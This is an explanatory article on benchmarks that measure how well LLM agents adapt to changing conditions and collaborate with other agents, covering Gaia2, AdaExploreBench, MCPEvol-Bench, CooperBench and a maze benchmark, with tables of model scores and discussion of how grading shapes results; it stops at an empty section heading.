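# Benchmarks for adaptability and collaboration in LLM agents, and why results vary across models

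## What do these benchmarks test, and how is one built?

Benchmarks for adaptability test an AI agent in a setting that changes while it works, and benchmarks for collaboration give several agents a job they have to do together. Each benchmark has a fixed set of problems and a fixed scoring method, so that researchers can compare agents.

The need for such tests has grown with the use of agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, note that people hand more work to agents, which then run into other people's agents over the same codebase, calendar or budget. Their results also show that comparing models is hard because which one collaborates best depends on conditions the benchmark's builder chooses. In one test, teams of agents had to book urgent patients into a clinic that was already full. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams running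 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best of the five models, with 70% success. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, Opus 5 stayed at about 71%, while the other four models rose to between 82% and 93%.

### Agents and scaffolds

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between requests and cannot act outside the conversation (Qi, Ma and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*). An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop. A tool is a function, such as sending an email or editing a file, that the model can call by writing a command in a set format.

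The software that runs the model in a loop is called the scaffold (or harness, in some papers). It gives the model the task, a list of tools and a record of events so far. The model writes a command, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or hits a limit.

A test score therefore belongs to the model and the scaffold together, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes in its definitions. The effect can be large. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had one model, Grok-3-mini, play the same deal of a cooperative card game ten times under each of several scaffolds. With a bare description of the game it averaged 12.2 points out of 25. With a list of what each hidden card could still be, and instructions to work out the probabilities, it averaged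 16.1. (One of the ten bare games ended early at 3 points. Without it the lower average would be 13.2, so some of the difference is bad luck.)

### The parts of a benchmark

A scenario is one test problem, with its starting state, rules and scoring. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta whose scenarios take place on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps and 101 tools. To write a scenario, a human annotator explores the phone of an invented user, composes a request from that user, schedules events that will happen during the scenario, and lists the changes to the phone that a correct solution must make. Other annotators then check the scenario independently.

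A run is one attempt at a scenario. In Gaia2, a run ends when the agent passes or fails, time runs out, the record of the run grows too long for the model to take in, or the agent reaches 200 steps.

The next part is the grader, the program or language model that decides whether the run succeeded. An agent's own account of its work is unreliable. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Gaia2's grader compares every change the agent made with the annotator's list. The agent can look things up as often as it likes without penalty. Details such as a contact's ID must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is acceptable.

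Graders made of ordinary code are fast and consistent, but they can reject a good solution that their author did not foresee. Language models handle free text better but are less consistent. Froger and colleagues tested a grader that combines the two, and a language model alone, against human verdicts on 450 runs. The combined grader agreed with the humans 98% of the time, and the language model alone agreed 72% of the time. Only 53% of the runs that the language model passed deserved to pass. Errors that large could easily hide the difference between two good models.

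Builders also have to show that their problems are solvable. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, the two agents add different features to the same code, and neither sees the other's assignment. The team wrote unit tests (small programs that check whether code does what it should) for every feature. For each group of features, they also wrote one joint solution that passes all the tests, which shows that a good pair could succeed. In 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write code that conflicts too. The grader merges the two agents' work, and the pair passes only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

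### From runs to a score

The main score reported is usually pass@1, the share of scenarios an agent solves on the first attempt, averaged over runs. Froger and colleagues ran every scenario three times, so a scenario solved in two of the three runs counts as two thirds. The best model in their comparison, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, reached 42%. This average is a poor measure of consistency. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent solves the same scenario in all of k attempts.

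Agents behave differently from run to run, so repeating a test would give a slightly different score. Many papers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, which is a range around the score. If researchers repeated the whole test many times and calculated a range the same way each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true success rate. A wide range usually means few runs or very uneven results.

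*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The range of uncertainty is wider for similar questions because chance also affects which questions end up in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the exact questions without differing clearly on similar ones. The intervals in *Worse Together* apply only to the 77 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues tested, not to how the same agents would do at another clinic.

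### Adaptation, coordination and collaboration

Papers use these words loosely, though CooperBench, unusually, includes a glossary. It defines collaboration as two or more agents working towards a shared goal. Coordination means fitting one's actions and messages to those of others, and it does not require a shared goal. For example, two drivers merging into one lane coordinate even though they are going to different places. Adaptation means correctly changing a plan or belief after the environment, the rules or a partner has changed, and an agent can do it alone.

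Suppose two agents, each with half the facts, have to arrange a sofa delivery. Agent A knows which sofa to deliver and when the shop's vans are free. Agent B knows the customer's address and when somebody will be home. Halfway through, the customer writes to B that the sofa should go to a different flat across town.

A test of adaptation would check that the final booking has the new address and that everything the customer's message did not affect, such as the choice of sofa, is unchanged. It should also include scenarios in which the message changes nothing; otherwise, an agent that rebooks after every message would get full marks. A single agent with all the facts could take this test.

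To score coordination, the grader would have to check how the two agents' actions fit together. For example, it would check whether B passed on the new address before A sent the van, whether both agents booked a van, and whether B planned for the same Tuesday that A meant.

A test of collaboration would score the delivery itself and set it beside a solo baseline, the score of one agent that has both halves of the facts and does the whole job. If the single agent gets 90 sofas out of 100 to the right door and the pair gets 60, the collaboration gap is 30 points. (CooperBench calls this the coordination gap.)

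Now suppose the sofa arrives at the old flat. B may have missed the customer's message, B may have read it but not told A, or B may have told A, who kept to the route already planned. A grader that checks only where the sofa ended up scores all three cases zero, although each would need a different fix.

### Origins in cooperative games

Researchers were measuring these abilities in games before language models could play them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi, in which two to five players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and share one score of up to 25. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a reward for each onion soup they serve.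 Both papers studied reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and both found that programs trained with copies of themselves did much worse with an unfamiliar partner. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) first reported on LLM agents in both games. Its GPT-4-turbo agent beat the specially trained programs in three of five Overcooked kitchens, but LLM agents struggled in Hanabi, where a player has to work out what a partner knows and intends. *BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a tank game with seven stages, ranging from one agent finding its way to a base to eight agents in four teams. The models in those early tests are now out of date, but Hanabi is still hard for newer ones. Of the 17 that Ramesh and colleagues tested, the best averaged about 15 points, while expert human players score more than 20.

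### The main design choices

Benchmarks meant to test teamwork can require very different things, and so can tasks within a single benchmark. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), a team running on Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18% of the available reward on tasks where agents had to act at the same moment, and 7% on tasks where they had to gather materials, meet at a site and build something together. Five design choices account for much of this variety.

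In most older agent benchmarks, the world changes only when the agent acts, and the agent can take as long as it likes. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform underneath Gaia2, calls adaptation to changing conditions a critical skill that such static tests leave out. In one Gaia2 scenario, the user is due to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend writes back to suggest another time. The clock also runs while the model is thinking. Another scenario tells the agent to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes, so a careful model can fail by being too slow. CooperBench falls between the two kinds of benchmark. Only the two agents change the code, but they work at the same time, and a message can arrive at any point.

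Some benchmarks give each agent only part of the information, because if every agent sees everything, one can do the job alone and ignore the others. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gives two agents copies of the same small maze, each with a different half of the squares hidden, and requires them to agree on every move. In the solo baseline, one agent gets both copies and still has to combine them. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits the evidence for a quiz question between two agents, or gives five agents private calendars and asks them to find a free 20-minute slot.

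Split information also requires grounding, which means making sure both parties understand words, positions and plans in the same way. In one maze run, an agent gave positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. The mismatch did not show at once because the start and the goal both lay on the diagonal, where the order makes no difference. These tasks work best when they are easy for one agent. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses tasks that are trivial to solve alone, so that any drop in a pair's score points to coordination and not to a lack of skill.

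Benchmarks differ in whether the agents share a goal. Hanabi players share a score. In *Worse Together*, each agent serves a different user, and the users compete for something scarce, such as an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. A test like this has to specify whose success counts. Paliskara and colleagues mostly score the outcome for the group, so agents can each act sensibly for their own user and still produce a poor result.

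**Who are the partners?** Most tests team a model with copies of itself. This is simple to run but doesn't show how well the model would work with an unfamiliar partner, a problem known as ad hoc teamwork. Pairing two different models requires more tasks. In CooperBench, a group of six features yields 15 tasks for a same-model pair and 30 for a mixed pair, since either model can take either feature. BattleAgentBench uses the same small reference model for every player outside the tested team. This makes the comparison fair, but every score then depends partly on how that model behaves.

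Some benchmarks score only the result, while others also measure the process. CooperBench's headline score depends only on whether the merged code passes its tests. MultiAgentBench, as *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it, also gives credit for milestones along the way and for the quality of coordination. MASBench counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that agents use in messages to each other. When Chu and colleagues made a pair of DeepSeek-V3.2 agents use a fixed set of message types on the quiz questions, the score rose only from 54.4 to 55.2, but the messages shrank from 716 tokens to 208, a reduction that scoring the answers alone would have missed.

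Process scores could also distinguish between the failed sofa deliveries. But someone has to decide in advance what good teamwork looks like, so a pair that succeeds in an unexpected way may lose marks.

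## How is adaptation to changing conditions tested?

Benchmark builders change conditions in three main ways. They send new events while the agent is working, alter a hidden rule without telling the agent, or repeat the same task with different versions of the agent's tools. The tests differ widely in how much they help the agent notice the change, which affects what their scores mean.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

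Meta's Gaia2 benchmark gives the agent a simulated smartphone, which receives emails, messages and cancellations during the run. Each phone holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of contacts, chats, emails and other content.

The annotator arranges the user's request, the scheduled events and the actions of a correct solution in a graph. An arrow from A to B means B cannot happen before A, and items with no path between them can happen in any order. The annotator can also set delays, such as having a friend reply one minute after the request.

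According to *ARE*, the scenario runs in turns. A turn starts when the agent receives a request or an event and ends when the agent reports back to the user. The clock runs during a turn, even while the model is thinking, and stops between turns. If the agent has nothing to do until somebody replies, it can call a waiting tool, which skips ahead to the next event. Before each request to the model, the scaffold adds any new notifications to the record. By default, these cover new emails, messages and calendar changes, but not background events such as a new flat coming up for rent.

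In an April 2026 conference talk, Froger and colleagues showed a scenario from the Adaptability split, the 160 scenarios that test this skill. The user asks the agent to schedule a call with Kaitlyn for 9 AM the next day and one with Adelaide for 8 AM on Friday, and to email the details. The user also tells the agent to update the calendar if either person reschedules, to cancel and notify the attendees if there is a conflict, and to email to ask about a new time if either person cancels.

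The agent adds the calls to the calendar, sends the emails and reports to the user. Then Adelaide cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday at 9 AM. The agent now has to resolve the Friday morning clash, delete outdated calendar entries and update the other apps with the new schedule.

The grader checks each turn separately. It first checks that the agent called each tool that changes the phone as many times as the annotated solution does. If the solution sends two emails and the agent sent three, the run fails at this step. The grader then looks for a match for each annotated action, in the order of the graph. The tool and the details must match, with a language model judging free text such as the message to Adelaide. The agent must also have done everything the graph puts before that action. If the scenario sets a time, the agent must act between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after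 it. The run passes only if every annotated action has a match.

This grader is reliable. Humans agreed with 99% of its passing verdicts, and it passed 95% of the runs that humans judged should pass. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which repackages many benchmarks to run on one system, reports that the annotated solutions pass on all 800 public scenarios, so a perfect score is possible.

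It is also strict enough to fail an agent that puts a call in the wrong slot, spots the mistake and corrects it, even though the calendar ends up right. Froger and colleagues chose this because a check of the final state alone would pass agents that damage something and then repair it. That makes sense for safety but is odd in a test of adaptability, since noticing and fixing one's own mistake is a useful kind of adaptation.

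The Adaptability score also doesn't measure whether an agent can notice a change that nobody mentioned. Annotators had to state in the request what the agent may do if something changes, though without giving away the exact steps, and the agent then receives a notification of the change. To pass, the agent must follow a conditional instruction across several apps and ignore the misleading events that annotators add as distractors.

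A low score can also have little to do with adaptation. When the annotated solution is available, the platform can start the next turn only if the agent has passed the current one. An agent that gets Kaitlyn's first appointment wrong never receives Adelaide's cancellation, and it scores the same zero as an agent that receives the cancellation and mishandles it.

### Gaia2 results by model

The scores below come from Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, which lists 16 models and settings. Execution scenarios require the agent to make a series of changes to the phone, with no unexpected events. Time scenarios have deadlines and last up to five minutes. Noise scenarios add random tool failures, altered tool interfaces and irrelevant messages. The overall score also includes Search, Ambiguity and Agent2Agent scenarios. In Agent2Agent, other agents replace the phone's apps.

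| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 1.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
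| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

GPT-5 at its high setting leads overall but is level with Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking on Adaptability, where their 1.7-point gap is smaller than the margin of error of about 2 points on each score. Some models have unusual profiles. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do about equally well on Execution, but DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 31% on Adaptability and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 17.5%.

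The Noise scores depend heavily on how much noise the builders add. On a smaller set of scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31% with no noise, 35% with a little, 24% at the default level and 8% at the highest. (The rise from 31% to 35% is probably chance.)

None of these models is newer than 2025. In a copy of the leaderboard saved in June 2026, the newest entry is from September 30, 2025. Researchers have kept using Gaia2 since then, but often with changes that make scores hard to compare. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses a subset of 128 scenarios. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on some of the public scenarios and uses a different language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to judge free text.

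*OmnilingualGAIA2* (August 2026), a multilingual version of GAIA2, offers one hint about how newer models do. It covers Execution, Search, Ambiguity and Adaptability, but leaves Time, Noise and Agent2Agent for later, apparently because the best agents are still furthest from solving those, even in English. If so, agents have probably improved more on Adaptability than on handling deadlines and noise.

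### Thinking time and deadlines

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they act, and a setting controls how much. GPT-5 was tested on Gaia2 at three of these settings. As the setting increased from minimal to low to high, its Execution score rose from 32% to 53% to 69% and its Adaptability score rose from 19% to 30% to 40%, but its Time score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero.

Froger and colleagues reran the Time scenarios with the clock stopped while the model was thinking, to find out whether GPT-5 couldn't plan around deadlines or was just too slow. GPT-5 at the high setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Stopping the clock therefore turned Sonnet's lead of about 8 points into a GPT-5 lead of about the same size. GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the scenarios when its thinking time didn't count, so speed is only part of the problem.

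The scaffold could also have been holding the models back, because it allows only one tool call at a time. Froger and colleagues tried a version that allows several calls at once. This saved GPT-5 at the low setting an average of 207 seconds per Time scenario, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Sonnet's score rose only from 8.1% to 9.5%. The agent has to act within a 30-second window, so saving even several minutes doesn't help if it still acts too late.

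More reasoning doesn't always make an agent slower overall. The Thinking version of Claude 4 Sonnet writes more at each step than the ordinary version but takes fewer steps, and it did slightly better on both Adaptability and Time.

The Time score depends on the company's servers as well as on the model. Froger and colleagues corrected for outages and rate limits, but not for the ordinary speed at which a server produces text, so a company could raise its model's score by moving it to faster hardware. It is fair to count server speed for a user who needs a cab in three minutes, but the results with the clock stopped are more useful to a researcher comparing how well models understand deadlines. Froger and colleagues suggest that future agents should think briefly about routine steps and save long reasoning for when there is time.

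### Rules that change without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) removes both the notification and the advance instructions. Each of its 256 scenarios gives the agent a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. In one, the agent schedules work orders in a factory and has four possible actions, from mildest to strongest: keep the current sequence, resequence the work order on its line, authorise overtime, or move the work order to another line.

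Each work order comes with eight measurements, such as the hours of labour remaining and whether the line is speeding up or slowing down. At any time, only three of them matter, and a hidden rule combines them into a score that decides which action is best. The rule belongs to one of four families. In the additive family, the score depends on a weighted sum,

e = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where each x is a measurement on a scale from −1 to 1, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A higher e calls for a stronger action. A negative weight means that the action should get milder as the measurement rises. In the other families, the weakest of the three measurements decides, or the strongest does, or the agent has to check them in a fixed order of priority. The agent knows the four families but not which one applies.

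The agent handles 12 batches of eight work orders each. Before each batch, it can make up to 16 test cases, or probes, and see how well each of the four actions would work on them. It then chooses actions for the real batch and sees how well they did. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes. One measurement that mattered is replaced by another, and one of the remaining measurements reverses its effect.

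The scaffold keeps the agent's probes and past scores in the record but removes earlier work orders and the actions chosen for them. A sudden run of bad scores therefore suggests that something has changed, but the agent needs new probes to find out what.

The main measure is calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for an action that is nearly the best:

calibrated accuracy = (p − r) / (1 − r)

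Here p is the agent's average credit and r is the average credit for choosing at random. If random choices earn 0.5 and the agent earns 0.8, its calibrated accuracy is 60%. Random choices score 0% on average, and perfect choices score 100%.

To find out where agents go wrong, Wang and colleagues repeated the test under three other conditions. In one, the rule never changes. In another, the agent can still see all its past work orders and results, so it gets evidence without having to look for it. In a third, it has to make a minimum number of probes before every batch. The table gives the change in each model's score, in points, under each condition. (Gemini 3.8 Flash took only the main test.)

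| Model | Main score (%) | Rule stays fixed | Past cases visible | Probing compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | +0.6 | +4.7 | −7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | +14.7 | +17.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | +12.8 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | +6.0 | +16.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | +2.2 | +15.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | +0.1 | +15.9 | +2.0 |
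| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | +0.6 | +5.7 | −4.1 |

Agents seem to have more trouble finding evidence than dealing with the change of rule. Across the seven models, making past cases visible raised scores by 10.3 points on average, and keeping the rule fixed raised them by 5.3. The average score fell slightly when agents were required to probe more. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents choose uninformative probes, though they did not measure the quality of the probes directly.

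Each agent also had to state, just before the change and again at the end, which measurements mattered and in which direction. In 36% of runs, the agent gave exactly the same answer both times, although the rule had changed. This happened in 66% of runs for GPT-6 Luna and 12% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across all eight models, agents identified 33.5% of the replacements, where a new measurement started to matter, but only 10.8% of the reversals, where a familiar measurement changed direction.

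In one factory run, GPT-6 Sol missed a reversal in the rules despite having evidence of it. A slowing line called for a stronger action at first, but a milder one after the change. Sol made two probes that were identical except that the line was slowing down in one and speeding up in the other. Overtime worked better on the line that was speeding up, contrary to the old rule. Yet when a real order came in on a line that was slowing sharply, Sol chose the strongest action, moving the order to another line, and scored −0.33. The right choice, resequencing, would have scored 0.50. At the end of the run, Sol correctly named the new measurement that mattered but still gave the old direction for the effect of line speed.

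The six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, each was still 7 to 19 points below its level before the change.

The conditions are not perfectly comparable. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it could see its past cases, apparently because it relied on them too much. It cut its average number of probes from 42 to 17 and almost stopped repeating old ones, so it had little chance of discovering that the old cases were no longer a good guide. GPT-6 Sol's performance fell after the rule changed and did not fully recover, although it gained only 0.6 points when the rule stayed fixed. With a fixed rule it made far fewer probes, averaging 57 instead of 99, so the two conditions differ in more than the rule change.

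The models also ran with different settings. Both GPT-6 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could write up to 32,768 tokens in one response, while the other four had a limit of 8,192. This may explain some of the difference between the top and bottom of the table, but not all of it, because Qwen3.8-27B scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Luna despite having the smaller limit and a lower reasoning setting.

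### Tools that change between versions

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers, and their developers update them over time. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

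Old versions of servers often no longer run, so the team made new versions for its benchmark. It had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 servers in rounds, with one change per round. Claude chose from 11 kinds of change that the team had seen in real updates, such as adding a tool, adding an optional setting or rewording a description. Another model tested whether the altered tools worked. An agent attempts each of 201 tasks with the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five. A typical task offers about 26 tools and needs about four calls. A language model scores the result from 1 to 10.

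| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5% | 6.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14% | 5.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −14% | 5.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 6.40 | 5.72 | −11% | 4.52 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2% | 4.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15% | 4.32 |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.07 | −12% | 4.24 |
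| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | −13% | 3.84 |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15% | 3.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.13 | −7% | 3.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2% | 3.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +1% | 3.20 |

To calculate the stability score, Liu and colleagues take a model's three scores on each task, subtract their standard deviation (a measure of spread) from their mean, and average the results over all tasks. This rewards models that are both good and consistent, but it ignores the order of the scores. A model that scores 8, 8 and 5 on a task as its tools change gets the same result, 7 − 1.73 = 5.27, as one that scores 5, 8 and 8. The formula also penalises ordinary variation between runs, which would happen even if the tools stayed the same.

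Some changes lowered scores much more than others. Adding a tool reduced the score by an average of 0.96 and rewording a tool's description by 0.81, while removing a tool reduced it by only 0.13. The three strongest models kept writing valid tool calls, but their planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%.

A task about train tickets shows how a small change to a tool's description can lower an agent's score. The agent has to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai, using a ticket tool that accepts either a city's name or a station code. With the original description, the agent searched by city and found all the trains. The new description added that another tool could look up station codes, though searching by city still worked. The agent looked up one code for each city and searched only between those two stations, so it missed trains from other stations and its score fell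 from a perfect mark to 5.

The benchmark measures how well an agent copes with different versions of its tools, which matters to anyone who relies on the agent month after month. It doesn't test whether the agent can change course partway through a job, because each run starts from scratch with the current tool descriptions. The agent has no earlier plan to revise and may not know that anything has changed.

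The drop in scores may also come partly from the tasks. Liu and colleagues wrote them for the original servers and discarded any that those servers could not handle well, so the tasks were likely to suit other versions less. In a check with 50 real older versions, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones, and the two Claude 4.6 models also did worse with the older ones. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that updates cause problems for agents. But the older versions came first, so the real updates went along with higher scores on these tasks. Both the original drop and this result would make sense if agents do best with the version the tasks were written for.

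### Do the three tests measure the same ability?

The tests measure different skills, so an agent could be good at one without being good at the others. In Gaia2, the agent learns of the change from a notification and already has instructions for dealing with it. The hard part is carrying them out, sometimes under time pressure. In AdaExploreBench, the agent has to suspect a change, choose good probes and give up a rule that used to work, but it has no time limit. In MCPEvol-Bench, the agent has to read the current instructions carefully.

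The benchmarks have almost no models in common, so it is hard to check whether models keep their rank from one to another. Gaia2 and AdaExploreBench share none, and AdaExploreBench and MCPEvol-Bench share only Qwen3.5-9B. Gaia2 and MCPEvol-Bench share three: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. These three rank in that order on both Gaia2's Adaptability split and MCPEvol-Bench after five rounds of changes. Llama comes first, however, if they are ranked by how little their scores fell as the tools changed. Its score did not fall, while Gemini's fell by 13% and GPT-4o's by 15%.

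The 16 Gaia2 entries on Meta's leaderboard rank in almost the same order by Execution as by Adaptability, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). So the Adaptability split mostly measures the same general skill with tools as the Execution split, where nothing unexpected happens. The correlation between Adaptability and Time is only 0.42, but most Time scores are so close to zero that their order is partly luck.

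To separate adaptation from general skill, AdaExploreBench and MCPEvol-Bench both test the same model with and without a change in conditions. But the size of the drop is misleading for weak models, whose scores are low even without the change and can't fall far. On AdaExploreBench, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-6 Sol both scored 0.6 points higher when the rule stayed fixed, although on the main test, where the rule changes, Llama-3.1-8B scores 8% and GPT-6 Sol scores 62%.

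The fairest comparison is between models that start with similar scores. With the original tools in MCPEvol-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were within 0.1 points of each other, so a test with fixed tools would have shown almost no difference between them. After five rounds of changes, Opus was about half a point ahead of the other two. With the real older versions, Opus lost 4%, while the other two each lost about 12%.

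## Can collaboration be measured apart from individual skill?

A test of collaboration needs a solo baseline, just as a test of adaptation needs a score from unchanged conditions. In CooperBench, pairs of agents running on Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, passed 5% of the tasks, while pairs running on MiniMax-M2 passed 14%. A single agent doing both halves of the job passed 6% with Qwen and 36% with MiniMax. Working in pairs therefore lowered MiniMax's score by about 22 percentage points and Qwen's by only about 1, even though the Qwen pairs passed fewer tasks. Most of the Qwen pairs' failures probably come from weak coding, which better teamwork would not fix.

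The size of the collaboration gap also depends on whether it is measured in points or as a share of the solo score. Khatua and colleagues point out that a model falling from 50% to 30% and one falling from 80% to 60% both lose 20 points, but the weaker model loses 40% of its solo score and the stronger one 25%. The baseline should also match the team's job in everything except the teamwork, which is hard to arrange. A single agent doesn't have to talk to a partner, but it also sees all the information and has nothing to merge at the end.

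### The maze benchmark

Davidson and colleagues designed their maze benchmark to measure collaboration separately from individual skill. They tested 32 models on 6×6 text mazes in which about 30% of the squares are walls and the shortest route is usually seven to nine steps. Most models can solve at least part of such a maze alone, so their scores have room to fall when they collaborate.

Each model works under three conditions. With the full map, one agent sees every square and writes a complete route. With the split map, one agent gets both half-hidden copies of the maze. In a same-model pair, each agent gets one of the copies, and the two take turns writing messages, up to 50.

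The drop in performance from the full map to the split map shows how hard it is for one agent to combine the information. Any further drop when a pair of agents does the task is the collaboration gap, because the two agents together have the same information that the single agent had with the split map.

The two agents in a pair must agree on each move and give a code word at the goal, but they can otherwise communicate however they like, using coordinates, directions or anything else. GPT-4.1 reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route. A program then checks the route under many possible coordinate systems and accepts the most favourable reading.

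The main score gives partial credit:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest path is 8 steps and the run ends 2 steps from the goal, the score is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. A pair that never leaves the start scores 0, and a pair that ends 10 steps from the goal scores −0.25.

### Which models lost the most in the maze

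About half of the models scored nearly perfectly with the full map. Splitting the map into two partial copies clearly lowered the scores of about a third of them. Nearly all scored lower when they had to work with a copy of themselves than when they had the split map alone. The table shows results for some of these same-model pairs.

| Model | Average score | Mazes finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
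| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

Partial credit makes the weak pairs look better than they are. GPT-4.1-mini can solve these mazes alone, but a pair of GPT-4.1-mini agents reaches the goal in only 1% of runs. The pair still scores 0.39 because it typically gets about three steps closer to the goal on an eight-step route.

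OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both excel at solving mazes alone, but GPT-5 does much better in pairs. Davidson and colleagues found no failed solo runs from either model when they selected runs to grade a second time. Pairs of o3 agents finished 66% of the mazes, while pairs of GPT-5 agents finished 97%. The performance of GPT-5 pairs also dropped very little on larger mazes of 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 squares, while that of the four other strong models in that test dropped considerably.

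Some of the worst results come from small distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. GPT-5-nano finished 5% of the mazes against 97% for GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite finished 4% against 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Davidson and colleagues suspect that distillation loses some of the ability to collaborate. Their comparison alone can't show this, because the distilled models are also smaller and weaker in general. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they also class as distilled, finished about two thirds of the mazes.

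Model size doesn't fully explain the results either. Grok-3-mini finished 82% of the mazes, while the larger Grok-3 finished only 13%. According to its developer, xAI, Grok-3-mini is not a distilled model. Reasoning models, which generate extended reasoning before answering, generally did better in pairs than other models.

A few scores reflect the grading more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore the maze separately. The instructions don't clearly forbid this, but the grading program can't follow it. The few GPT-5 failures occurred because the program misread the route. Sonnet 4 also does better with some other models than with a copy of itself.

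### Grounding failures

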